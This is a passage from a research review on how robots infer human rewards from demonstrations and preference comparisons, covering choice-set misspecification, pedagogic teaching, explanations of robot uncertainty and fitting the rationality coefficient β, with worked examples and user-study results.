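|---|---|---|---|
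| Separate coefficients only after an explanation | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| No separate coefficients | −0.018 | −0.016 | −0.017 |
| Separate coefficients in all conditions | Not significantly different from explanation | Not significantly different from explanation | +0.021 |

Without separate coefficients, explained demonstrations reduced the reward as much as unexplained ones did. Adding the coefficients to the explained demonstrations improved the result by 0.038 (p < 0.001), which is almost all of the 0.039 difference between the explanation and unguided conditions in the main comparison. When the researchers used the coefficients in every condition, the explanation condition still had the best average, but no difference between conditions was significant (p ≥ 0.183).

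Merker and colleagues argue that only an explanation justifies the separate coefficients, because otherwise the robot can't know what the person was attending to. That is a good reason not to rely on the coefficients without an explanation. But the robot chooses which feature to ask about before the person gives any new demonstrations, so it could also apply the coefficients without saying anything. The study doesn't establish that this would work worse, but it had only 12 participants, so it doesn't establish equal performance either.

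The demonstrations themselves help explain why the coefficients mattered so much. The average value of the named feature was almost the same in every condition:

| Average value of the named feature, higher is better | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from people | 0.412 | 0.393 | 0.418 |
| Distance from the laptop | 0.378 | 0.360 | 0.380 |

The spread changed much more than the average. With an explanation, the spread of the named feature was about 4.5 times as large as in the unguided condition for distance from people and 2.2 times as large for distance from the laptop, partly because participants disagreed about whether to keep a safe distance or get as far away as possible. The spread of the other features also grew, but by less in each task, to between 1.1 and 3.4 times its unguided size. After an explanation, participants mostly said they had emphasized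 the feature the robot named, whereas after watching the robot's own path they often misidentified the problem. These findings suggest that explanations directed people's attention, but that people interpreted the request in different ways and were less careful about the other goals. The separate coefficients limited how much their looser behavior on those goals could spoil what the robot had already learned.

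The increase in spread has other possible explanations. Merker and colleagues averaged each participant's demonstrations and then compared the averages, so the spread measures differences between people, not how consistent each person was. Participants also chose which of eight target positions to move the mug to, and different positions can produce different feature values.

The study therefore supports the combination of telling the person what the robot is uncertain about and interpreting the new demonstrations accordingly. It provides little evidence that people demonstrate a feature better once they hear its name. A larger study could test this by using the same coefficients in every condition from the start.

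Explanations didn't make the work noticeably easier. Average workload scores were 25.6 with an explanation, 28.1 unguided and 28.3 after watching a rollout, and the differences were not significant. Participants moved the same heavy arm the same number of times in all three conditions. Five participants preferred explanations, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. Some who liked the rollout found it easier to fix a path they could see than to think about an abstract feature. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues keep the explanation but replace the new demonstrations with preference queries, so people no longer have to move the arm.

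### When the person can't do any better

All of this assumes that people can show the right behavior once they think of it. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) studies people who can't show it. For example, someone steering an assistive arm with a joystick may want to keep a cup upright but lack the control to do so. If the cup tips the same way every time, a robot that checks for high variance across demonstrations won't detect a problem.

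A person's *choice set* is the set of demonstrations they could give. The denominator of the Boltzmann formula sums over this set. Most IRL methods instead include every path that the robot's joints allow, so they treat the perfectly level path as one that the person considered and rejected.

Suppose the best this person can do is spill 75 percent of the coffee. The robot considers two explanations: the person wants to keep the coffee in the cup, or the person wants to spill it. The reward is the fraction of coffee kept under one explanation and the fraction spilled under the other. With β = 4 and both explanations equally likely at first, the robot's conclusion depends on the options it assumes:

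| Amounts the person could have spilled | Belief that they want the cup upright, after one demonstration | After three identical demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent | 12 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 75 or 100 percent | 73 percent | 95 percent |

If the robot assumes the person could choose from all five options, the demonstration looks like a poor attempt at keeping the cup upright and a fairly good attempt at emptying it. But of the two options the person really had, it is the better one for keeping the cup upright. Repeating the demonstration makes the robot more confident in whichever goal it has inferred, so if it has assumed the wrong options, more teaching makes the mistake worse.

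A robot rarely knows what someone is capable of, so Jonnavittula and Losey ask whether it is safer for the robot to assume the person has too many options or too few. They first consider a person who always makes the best choice available. If the robot assumes too many options, one of them may be better than the demonstration under the person's true reward, and the robot then rules out that reward. If it assumes too few, the true reward always remains possible, because the demonstration is still the best of the options the robot considers. In the extreme case, the robot considers only the demonstration, so every reward fits it perfectly and the robot learns nothing.

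The paper concludes that robots should err toward underestimating what people can demonstrate, since learning nothing is better than confidently learning the wrong goal, such as spilling coffee. The guarantee that underestimating is safer holds only if the person could have given every demonstration the robot considers and never makes a careless mistake.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, suggest almost the opposite, that robots should usually assume a person chose from a large set of options. This assumption can still lead to mistakes. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer a taste for flashy packaging. Inattention can therefore limit the options a person chooses from, just as a joystick can.

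They tested this on simulated people in small grid worlds, measuring regret against a robot that knew the correct options. The results depended on whether the person could reach the best behavior:

| Could the person show the best behavior? | Options the robot assumed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| No | All the real ones, plus others | 0.23 |
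| No | Some of the real ones, plus others | 2.06 |

The differences of 0.04 are small compared with the variation between runs. Extra options did more harm when the person could not demonstrate the best behavior, as when someone struggles with an assistive arm. The worst results came from lists that added impossible options and left out real ones. In the coffee example, dropping "spill everything" from the five-option list makes the demonstration the worst remaining attempt at keeping the cup upright, so the robot's belief that the person wants it upright falls from 12 to 5 percent.

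Freedman and colleagues recommend a large set of options partly because it makes this combination less likely. Their advice is reasonable for a capable person whose options the robot can't list exactly. Jonnavittula and Losey's advice is better suited to someone whose controls clearly prevent them from showing what they want. The two papers' findings about confidence also differ. When the person could reach the best behavior, Freedman and colleagues found that too small a set made the robot overconfident rather than cautious. However, Freedman and colleagues drew their sets at random and used the Boltzmann formula, while the proofs for the cautious approach assume a person who always chooses perfectly, so neither result gives a rule for every robot.

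### Comparing people with easier versions of what they did

The robot still needs a list of what the person can do. People who are trying to teach well rarely show their worst attempts, so the robot could wait a long time to see their full range. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if someone can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and β is 5, the robot has at most a 29 percent chance of seeing the cup flipped over in 50 demonstrations.

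They have the robot invent alternatives that would have been about as easy for the person, or easier. Some add small random errors to the demonstrated path. Others come from simpler joystick commands. To find a path that takes less input, the robot minimizes

‖demonstrated path − new path‖² + λ‖joystick inputs‖₁²

The first term keeps the new path close to the original, and the second penalizes the total amount of input. A larger λ gives a simpler path that may be less similar to the original. Another version penalizes changes in the input instead, which produces paths that someone could create by holding the joystick steady.

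The choice set consists of the invented paths and the real demonstrations. If the person kept correcting the cup's angle, the invented paths with fewer corrections will spill more coffee. The robot can then infer that the corrections had a purpose, even though the cup still ended up tilted. This works only when the person's effort reveals their goal. If someone gives up on correcting the cup because the joystick is too difficult, their path may look much like the invented ones, and the robot then learns little about what they wanted.

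### Three tasks nobody could demonstrate properly

Jonnavittula and Losey tested this with ten Virginia Tech students, who used a two-axis joystick to steer a seven-joint arm. Each task prevented them from showing the desired behavior in a different way:

| Task | Obstacle to demonstrating it |
|---|---|
| Drop trash into a bin behind an obstacle | The arm had to rotate, but participants could control only the position of its hand |
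| Stack a marker precisely | The researchers added random noise to the arm's motion |
| Carry coffee upright | Moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup |

Participants gave three to five demonstrations of each task. The researchers used the same demonstrations to compare three robots that differed only in how they interpreted people's behavior. One assumed that people could have shown any path, another compared the demonstrations only with randomly disturbed versions, and the third also compared them with the simpler alternatives.

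The robot that assumed people could do anything copied their limitations. The one with simpler alternatives had the smallest error in its weights and the lowest regret. Jonnavittula and Losey show these results only in a chart, without a significance test. After seeing what each robot had learned, participants rated the full method higher than both other methods on seven-point scales (p < 0.01). They were asked whether each robot had learned their objective, whether it had gone beyond their demonstrations and whether they would trust it.

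These results are encouraging for cases where a person clearly can't show the target. But the researchers imposed the same artificial limitations on every participant. A person with a tremor or limited reach might struggle in ways that simplified joystick commands don't reproduce. Jonnavittula and Losey also acknowledge that their method needs tuning for each environment.

The study also had no task in which people showed exactly what they wanted. If someone tilts a cup on purpose to pour a little coffee into another one, a robot that is too ready to assume human error could decide that they meant to keep it upright. A fair test would mix deliberate and accidental tilts and measure how often the robot mistakes a deliberate tilt for an accident. This matters most when the robot can't check its interpretation. Jonnavittula (2024), in *Teaching Robots using Interactive Imitation Learning*, recommends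 the cautious approach for that situation, where demonstrations are poor and no corrections follow.

Later work from the same laboratory shows that a robot can rely too heavily on what people demonstrate. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) train a robot to choose actions directly, without inferring a reward. The robot may replace each demonstrated action with a nearby one if that makes the person's behavior simpler and more consistent. Twenty people used a joystick to teach a robot arm to play air hockey, sometimes missing the puck. Robots trained with this method hit the puck more often than those trained with three other imitation methods (p < 0.001 for each).

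The designer must set a limit on how far the robot may depart from people's demonstrations. In three simulated tasks that the same 20 people had taught, raising this limit improved performance at first, then worsened it as the robot oversimplified what they had meant. Sagheb and Losey warn that if the limit is much larger than people's actual errors, the robot can do worse than one that simply copies the demonstrations.

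## Experiments on how people teach and whether guidance helps

A person may know what they want and be able to demonstrate it, yet still choose an example that teaches the robot very little. Researchers have tested how well people choose examples, and whether advice or information from the robot helps them choose better. The results also matter for how the robot should interpret examples, because a robot that expects informative ones will draw stronger conclusions from whatever a person shows it.

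### Choosing an example

Demonstrations are most informative when the teacher chooses between options that are nearly equal. Suppose crossing a dark square on a map takes a robot ten times as much energy as crossing a light one. If a teacher takes a detour over 12 light squares to avoid 4 dark ones, the robot can infer only that a dark square takes at least three times as much energy as a light one. If the detour covers 27 light squares to avoid 3 dark ones, the robot can infer that a dark square takes at least nine times as much.

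Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, wrote an algorithm that searches for such demonstrations. It draws sets of weights at random and, at each step, adds the demonstration that rules out the most sets, assuming the teacher always takes the best path. In simulation, a learner shown equally good paths from random starting points needed about 16 times as many demonstrations as one taught by the algorithm to perform similarly on two navigation tasks, and about eight times as many on two others.

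They then recruited 80 people online and gave each of them one of the four tasks. Participants clicked on a starting square and the computer drew the best path from there, so the results depended only on which examples people chose, not on how well they could steer. All participants were asked for the most informative paths, and half also read advice, including that a path is more informative if the alternatives near its start are good options too. In the table, uncertainty is the share of random weights that the demonstrations did not rule out.

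| Task | Optimal teachers, no advice | Optimal teachers, advice | Uncertainty, no advice | Uncertainty, advice | Uncertainty, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark and light ground cost the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Dark ground costs ten times as much | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| Two targets of equal value | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
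| One target worth twice the other | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

Of the 40 people given advice, 17 found an optimal set of demonstrations, compared with 5 of the 40 without it. Within single tasks, the reduction in uncertainty was significant in only one. In the paper's table, this is the task where dark ground carried a higher penalty, but in its text it is the task with equal targets. People with advice still did much worse than the algorithm. Some assumed that the longest path would be the most informative, and others started very close to the target.

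The measure of uncertainty also overstates how much a robot learns from close decisions, because it treats every path as proof of what the teacher wants. When two routes are nearly equal, a person steering by hand could easily take the wrong one. A robot that uses the Boltzmann formula allows for such mistakes, so it would rule out less after seeing the same path.

Practice might help more than written advice. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) had ten novices practice 90 demonstrations with a headset that displayed the right path, grip and speed, while ten others practiced without these cues. Both groups then taught without help. On block manipulation, robots taught by the cued group had a success rate 63 percentage points higher. Two months later, with no refresher, the cued group's advantage was 24 points on an obstacle task and 39 points on picking up fruit.

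However, these robots copied people's actions without inferring a reward, and the training taught people to be consistent. Consistency helps a robot that imitates, but thirty nearly identical demonstrations can leave the same ambiguity as one when a robot is inferring reward weights.

### Showing a task instead of just doing it

Cakmak and Lopes let people choose where a path started but not what it looked like. People who control the whole path can also change how they move to make their goal clearer. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model this as a choice of path based on what an observer would conclude from it:

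P(path | reward) ∝ P(observer infers this reward | path)^α

A larger α means the teacher more reliably picks the clearest path. For example, someone heading for a goal above and to the right can go right and then up, but the start of that path looks like a trip to another goal at the lower right. Going up first is just as short and less ambiguous.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved to one of three goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. For each of the two goals where the route could make a difference, those showing a partner took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach the goal (p < 0.001).

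The second experiment required people to teach feature weights. Fifty-eight people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each color either was safe or lost the person two points, which gave eight possible reward functions. People in the showing group expected another person to watch them and then cross a different grid, and that person's points would add to their own bonus.

| Behavior | Doing | Showing |
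|---|---|---|
| Variety of colored tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to colored tiles, after the first one | 82 percent | 87 percent |
| Times people returned to a square | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All three differences were significant (p < 0.01), although the two groups earned similar numbers of points. People in the showing group went out of their way to cross safe colors and sometimes looped over them. Ho and colleagues then ran a standard IRL algorithm on both sets of demonstrations. Its estimates were closer to the true weights when it used the showing group's demonstrations, even though the algorithm assumes that people are just doing the task.

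Exaggeration was fairly harmless in the tile game because each tile was either safe or dangerous, so nobody could overstate how safe it was. Ho and colleagues also prevented the algorithm from giving a positive weight to any tile except the goal. Without that limit, it could have given orange tiles a positive weight because teachers looped over them. A robot learning how far to keep a cup from a laptop has no such protection if a teacher swings its arm too wide.

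### Interpreting people as teachers

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether a robot should take into account that people may teach deliberately. They call a person *literal* if the person just tries to do the task well, and *pedagogic* if the person picks behavior that would inform a robot that expects a literal person. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes.

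In their example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and watches someone to find out whether walking on the grass is too. If it is, a literal person uses the grass and the pavement equally often, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both kinds of person stay on the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden, then sees the person on the pavement. A literal robot raises that probability to 67 percent, and a pedagogic robot raises it to 100 percent. If the person was literal and the grass was allowed, the pedagogic robot is certain of something false. The opposite mismatch does less damage, because a literal robot watching a pedagogic person is only less certain than it could be.

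Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general when the person and the robot share the same payoff:

payoff(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot) ≥ payoff(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ payoff(literal person, literal robot) ≥ payoff(literal person, pedagogic robot)

The first and last steps hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes. The middle step holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would. Real people might not meet this condition, because trying to teach could make them do worse.

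Milli and Dragan tested both robots on real people's demonstrations from the tile experiment. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. But the literal robot also did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pedagogic robot with people who were showing the task, where the theory predicts the opposite.

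One reason is that not everyone who tries to teach does it the way the pedagogic model predicts. That model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of the showing group, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 percent of the doing group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that 70 percent share, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one in this simulation, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

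A more accurate model of people does not necessarily help a robot infer what they want. Milli and Dragan found that a mixture of literal and pedagogic behavior predicted people's demonstrations much better, but the pedagogic robot inferred rewards no better when it used the mixture. They also prove that a model can be better at predicting behavior and worse at inferring its cause. Their example, translated to the coffee-cup task, has three laptop-first people and six person-first people. Two of the laptop-first people take the path on their own side and one takes the middle path. Two of the person-first people take the middle path and four take the path on the laptop's side.

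| Model of person-first people | Takes the middle path | Takes the laptop's side | Robot's belief in person-first weights after seeing the middle path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 33 percent | 67 percent | 50 percent |
| Distorted | 67 percent | 33 percent | 67 percent |

The accurate model makes the nine observed choices four times as probable as the distorted model does. Yet the distorted model leads to the better belief, because two of the three people on the middle path were person-first. Its error happens to cancel the error in the robot's starting belief, which was even odds although person-first people outnumbered the others two to one. This proves that better prediction doesn't guarantee better inference, but it doesn't establish why the pedagogic robot did badly with the tile demonstrations.

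Human observers seem to benefit from being told that someone is teaching. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) showed the 464 tile demonstrations to new participants and asked them to judge which colors were safe. Demonstrations from the showing group raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 1.5. Telling observers that the person was trying to show them the colors raised the odds by a factor of 1.14 (p < 0.05), whether or not it was true. If observers had reasoned like the pedagogic robot, the false description should have made them less accurate. It may instead have made them watch more closely.

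Milli and Dragan suggest making people better teachers instead of designing robots on the assumption that people teach well. Cakmak and Lopes's advice is a simple way to improve people's teaching. The evidence for a literal robot comes from a single game with eight possible rewards, but it is consistent with the proof. A robot at home will also rarely be able to identify who is trying to teach it.

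### Knowing what the robot has already learned

Good teachers also need to know what their student still has to learn. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, study this with preference pairs that the teacher creates. When a robot chooses a question, it doesn't know the answer, so it can expect to gain at most one bit, enough to rule out half of the weights it still considers possible. A teacher knows the answer and can sometimes find a pair that rules out three quarters of them, gaining the robot two bits.

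The teacher can lose this advantage if someone else has taught the robot in the meantime. Suppose a teacher thinks that half of all candidate weights are still possible, but another family member has narrowed them down to an eighth. Mirenzi and Admoni call this gap *teacher-model drift* and measure it as log₂(0.5 / 0.125), or 2 bits. The teacher then picks a pair that seems to rule out three quarters of the remaining weights. If the other person has already eliminated those weights, the robot learns nothing.

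The robot can reduce drift by showing the teacher a pair of its own. A *mean statement* summarizes what the robot currently believes. For a *ToM-2 statement* (short for second-order theory of mind), the robot estimates what the teacher thinks the robot knows. It then picks, from the pairs consistent with its own belief, the one that would correct the most of the teacher's outdated beliefs about what it knows. For example, if the teacher doesn't know that the robot has learned to put the mug behind the plate, the robot shows that, and the teacher can move on to something new.

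In simulations with 10 to 30 feature weights, robots that chose their own questions needed about 1.6 rounds per weight to reach an alignment of 0.8. Ideal teachers, who always knew what the robot had learned, needed 0.8 rounds per weight. Four teachers taking turns needed 1.1 without statements and about 0.95 with ToM-2 statements. Mean statements did not help when there were 20 or more weights.

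In the human study, 101 people taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. A picture showed them the correct arrangement. The reward had nine weights, three for each object. Each person completed five blocks of 16 rounds, alternating every two rounds with a simulated co-teacher whose teaching they couldn't see. In three of the blocks, participants built the teaching pairs themselves, with no statements, mean statements or ToM-2 statements. They had to put each statement into their own words before continuing.

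| ToM-2 statements compared with | Final alignment | Regret removed in participants' own rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No statements | d = 0.30 (p = 0.006) | d = 0.24 (p = 0.038) |
| Mean statements | d = 0.24 (p = 0.018) | d = 0.07 (p = 0.476) |

The effect size d is the average within-person difference divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences are normally distributed, d = 0.30 means about 62 percent of people do better with ToM-2 statements, and d = 0.07 means about 53 percent. Both effects are small, as Mirenzi and Admoni acknowledge.

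Final alignment averages over all the weights the robot still considers plausible, so it rises with certainty as well as accuracy, whereas regret depends on where the robot would put the objects. Final alignment also includes what the co-teacher achieved, and the co-teacher always knew exactly what the robot had learned, so it could teach whatever participants had missed. The statements didn't change the robot's own belief, so any real difference in alignment must have begun with the pairs that participants built. But the results don't establish that a ToM-2 statement made people's own teaching more useful than a simple summary did.

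Mirenzi and Admoni don't compare participants with the ideal co-teacher, although the two took turns teaching the same robot. They also leave out the remaining two blocks, in which the robot chose the questions. So the study doesn't show whether people achieve any of the advantage that ideal teachers have over robot-chosen questions. Cakmak and Lopes's results are a reason to doubt that they do, because most of their participants chose far less informative examples than an algorithm did, even though they too knew the target.

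### Letting the robot choose the question and the scene

A robot that chooses its own questions doesn't depend on people's skill at finding examples, but its questions still need to be informative. In *CRED*, the robot samples several sets of weights that it still considers plausible and plans the best path for each. It then selects the two paths whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty the most. It also repeats this search in imagined scenes with the objects moved or the ground changed, and asks about the scene that gives the best question. For example, if every sensible path misses the laptop, the robot can imagine a table where the laptop is in the way.

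In the user study, 25 people answered six queries per task with each of three methods. In one alternative, they compared random movements in randomly changed scenes. In the other, they compared paths based on the robot's current best guess, with some random variation, in a fixed scene. The assigned goal was to keep the robot from passing over electronics in the tabletop task and to keep it off asphalt roads in a delivery task.

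| Median result | CRED | Random movements, random scenes | Current best guess, fixed scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the target reward, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the target reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload, lower is better | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of comparison, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's advantage was significant in every comparison except the tabletop correlation against random movements. The gap there looks large (0.97 versus 0.75), but both methods had a few outliers, possibly because some participants hadn't followed the instructions.

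The random method did better with simulated people than with real ones. In the simulated delivery task, it did about as well as CRED. Its paths didn't have to reach the destination, which allowed more varied comparisons, and a simulated person can add up the rewards of aimless paths as easily as sensible ones. Real participants found these paths harder to interpret.

The correlations describe the inferred weights, not how the robot would behave. The researchers calculated them over a grid of feature values, including combinations that may not occur on any path. The tabletop target also weighted path length half as much as electronics, so a participant who cared only about the electronics could disagree with the reward used for scoring.

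### Telling people what to look at

Even when a question is well chosen, people may not notice the difference it is about. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues therefore combine better questions with the kind of explanation they had already used before new demonstrations.

The robot starts with a belief about the weights, formed from flawed demonstrations. A standard method keeps the flaws and uses its first questions to correct them. The *informed prior* adjusts the belief before the robot asks any questions. It keeps what the robot learned about well-taught features, discards what the robot learned about neglected ones, and moves the weights of irrelevant features, such as distance from an apple, toward zero. The robot is then most uncertain about the neglected features, so questions about those are the most informative.

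After naming the neglected feature, the robot interprets the person's answer as if they had considered only that feature. An explanation therefore changes which questions the robot asks and how it uses the answers, as well as what the person looks at.

Twelve people answered ten questions about each of two neglected features, distance from the laptop and distance from a person, with the prior alone, the explanation alone, both, and neither. The prior and the explanation each raised normalized reward more when the other was present (p = 0.002).

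| Compared with the standard method | Effect size d | p |
|---|---|---|
| Informed prior only | 1.36 | 0.003 |
| Explanation only | 1.55 | 0.001 |
| Both | 5.84 | < 0.001 |

These effects look much larger than those in Mirenzi and Admoni's study, but the two designs are hard to compare. Every participant here started with the same simulated demonstrations and pursued the same four goals, which left little variation between people, and d increases as that variation shrinks. Explanations also reduced average workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, and participants found the questions easier to answer.

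As in the study with demonstrations, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so it never discarded good evidence or directed people to the wrong feature. In the simulations, the robot had to work out the list itself and sometimes classified a well-taught feature as neglected. It then reset that feature's weight to zero, which left it with a worse starting estimate that took several answers to correct.

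The informed prior also helped in simulation, improving on the standard method by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. When Merker and colleagues added correct explanations to the standard method, its performance leveled off lower than it did without them. With the informed prior and one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined.

This happened because a simulated person who hears about the laptop ignores everything else. The robot can learn from the answers that distance from the laptop matters, but not how much it matters compared with keeping the cup upright. The robot caps the length of the weight vector at one. Suppose all four true weights are 0.5. If the answers push the laptop weight up to 0.9, the other three can't average more than about 0.25, and the alignment score falls to 0.83 even though every answer was correct.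 With the standard prior, the robot also never corrects the weights it wrongly gave the apple or the fork.

Real people may differ from the simulated person in two ways. First, a real person watching two animated arms may miss a small difference in laptop distance until someone mentions it. The simulated person considers every feature even without an explanation, so directing its attention to one can only remove information. Second, real people may keep the other goals in mind after an explanation. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the rest, and another preferred to balance them. If people sometimes choose the path that is worse on the named feature because it is much better on another, their answers will keep the named feature's weight from growing too large.

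The length of the study could also explain the difference. Participants answered only ten questions per feature, and the harm in simulation grows with the number of answers. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot should widen the person's focus once it has resolved the neglected feature, but they haven't tested when to do this or whether changing the instructions would confuse people. A study with more questions per feature would show whether real people's answers eventually cause the same harm.

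## Human data used to test models of teachers' mistakes

A robot that learns from people needs a model of their mistakes. The Boltzmann formula treats mistakes as random, with worse mistakes being less likely, and its rationality coefficient β sets how many to expect. Researchers can test the formula against recordings of people pursuing a known objective. Much of the evidence comes from three UC Berkeley studies, all co-authored by Anca Dragan, in which small groups played simple computer games.

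### Measuring how reliable a person is

Many researchers choose β, the assumed level of human rationality, by convention. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that some leave it out, which is the same as setting it to 1, and that others use one fixed value for every kind of feedback. One value may not suit every kind, because someone who struggles to steer a robot arm may have no trouble saying which of two paths looks better.

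Ghosal and colleagues therefore fit β separately for each kind of feedback. In a calibration phase, they tell a person which reward to pursue and record what the person does. They then find the β that makes those choices most probable. For each choice, the log-probability is

β r(chosen option) − log Σ exp(β r(option))

The sum is over all the options. The researchers know the reward r, so β is the only unknown. They add up this expression over all the choices and pick the β that gives the highest total.

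Suppose a robot can carry a cup along three paths, and the researchers ask someone to keep the cup away from a laptop. The far path has a reward of 1, the middle path 0.5 and the near path 0. In ten calibration demonstrations, the person takes the far path seven times, the middle path twice and the near path once, for an average reward of 0.8. With β = 1, the formula predicts an average of 0.66, and with β = 10 it predicts almost 1. The best fit is a β of about 2.1, where the predicted average matches the person's 0.8.

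### Why overestimating the coefficient does harm

Now the same person demonstrates an objective that the robot doesn't know. They take the far path four times and, because their hand slips, the near path once. The robot considers two explanations, equally likely at first. Either the person cares about the laptop, with the rewards above, or they don't care and choose each path a third of the time.

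| β the robot assumes | Chance of the far path if the person cares | Chance of the near path if the person cares | Belief that the person cares, after five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42 percent | 25 percent | 66 percent |
| 2.1 (fitted) | 68 percent | 8 percent | 81 percent |
| 10 | 99 percent | Under 0.01 percent | 1 percent |

At β = 10, the robot assumes that a person who cared about keeping coffee away from the laptop would almost never take the near path. One mistaken demonstration therefore outweighs four good ones, and the robot becomes nearly certain that the person doesn't mind. At β = 0.5, it favors the right explanation but is less sure.

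Ghosal and colleagues prove more general versions of both effects. If the person's choice falls short of the best option by an amount d, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most e^(−βd), a bound that shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person makes no mistakes, no other reward fits the choices better than the true one, whatever β the robot assumes. A robot that assumes too low a β for such a person is therefore less confident than it could be, but the evidence still doesn't favor a wrong reward over the true one.

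Their simulations in small grid worlds showed the same asymmetry. Assuming β = 1 led to high regret when the simulated person was less reliable than assumed, but did little harm when the person was more reliable. Underestimating β increased the error in the weights, even where it didn't increase regret. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that slightly underestimating β is safer than overestimating it in simulated grid worlds. With few demonstrations, its method did best when it assumed a β below the true one.

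A low β protects the robot less if someone makes the same mistake every time. If the mistake looks like a preference, each repetition adds evidence for that preference, so a low β only delays the wrong conclusion.

Ghosal and colleagues tested some systematic mistakes in simulation. Their simulated people were short-sighted, paid attention only to the most intense moments, or were too optimistic about chance events. Fitting β reduced regret for the first two biases but not for optimism. Regret was scaled so that 0 is the best possible behavior and 1 is no better than acting at random. When a simulated person was both short-sighted and attentive only to the most intense moments, average regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases.

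A fitted β can therefore help even when people's errors aren't random. But when people were extremely short-sighted, the robot still had trouble finding the right reward even though the Boltzmann formula fit their behavior well, because many different rewards explained that behavior about equally well.

### When a comparison is worth more than a demonstration

A demonstration can be more informative than a comparison because the person chooses from every possible path instead of just two. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, this was true only for fairly reliable people. At low values of β, the robot learned more from comparisons, even when people were equally reliable at both.

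Suppose only two of ten possible paths would show whether a person cares about the laptop. A very unreliable demonstrator chooses almost at random, so about 80 percent of the time they take one of the other eight paths, and the robot learns almost nothing about the laptop. If the robot instead asks them to compare the two informative paths, every answer is at least weak evidence. With a reliable person, a demonstration can be better because it shows which of many features matters to them, while a comparison might ask about a feature they don't care about.

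Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot that learns from both demonstrations and comparisons should take the demonstrations first. But Ghosal and colleagues show that when the demonstrator is unreliable, the robot may do better without demonstrations.

To make that choice, the robot needs a good estimate of β for each kind of feedback, so underestimating β is more harmful than before. If people are very good at comparisons but poor at demonstrations, a robot that underestimates their skill at comparisons may keep asking for demonstrations.

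### Seven people on a slippery grid

The user study had seven participants, aged 21 to 58. They moved a marker across a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colors. Each step was worth points that depended on the tile's color, and reaching the goal earned another 250. The point values stayed on the screen. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions.

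Ghosal and colleagues made the demonstrations difficult on purpose. The game advanced six steps per second, and if a participant didn't press a key in time, the marker kept moving in its last direction. Participants had unlimited time to compare paths and could see how many steps each one spent on each color.

For each reward function, the researchers fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four and then inferred the fifth. They compared the fitted β with the default of 1 in the resulting 35 trials.

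| Feedback the robot used | Regret with fitted β, compared with β = 1 | p |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Lower | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Whichever kind the robot chose to ask for | Lower | 0.0001 |

Ghosal and colleagues show the average regrets only in a chart, and the p-values don't measure how large the improvements were. They computed the error bars as if the 35 trials were independent, although each person contributed five. If they did the same in the significance tests, the p-values are probably too small.

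Participants were nearly perfect at comparisons, so the exact value of β made little difference there. The screen showed the point values and the number of steps, so they could work out the answer by arithmetic. People who compare two movements of a robot arm have no such numbers, so they may be much less reliable than this study suggests.

The study shows that a β measured on some assigned rewards can help with another assigned reward, but not that it helps with people's own preferences. During demonstrations, participants could watch their score change, which probably made them more careful than they would be at home. If so, a robot that relied on this calibration would overestimate β, which is more harmful than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to get someone to adopt a known reward, and suggest that robots could estimate β while the reward is still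 unknown.

### Whether a small error in the model can ruin the reward

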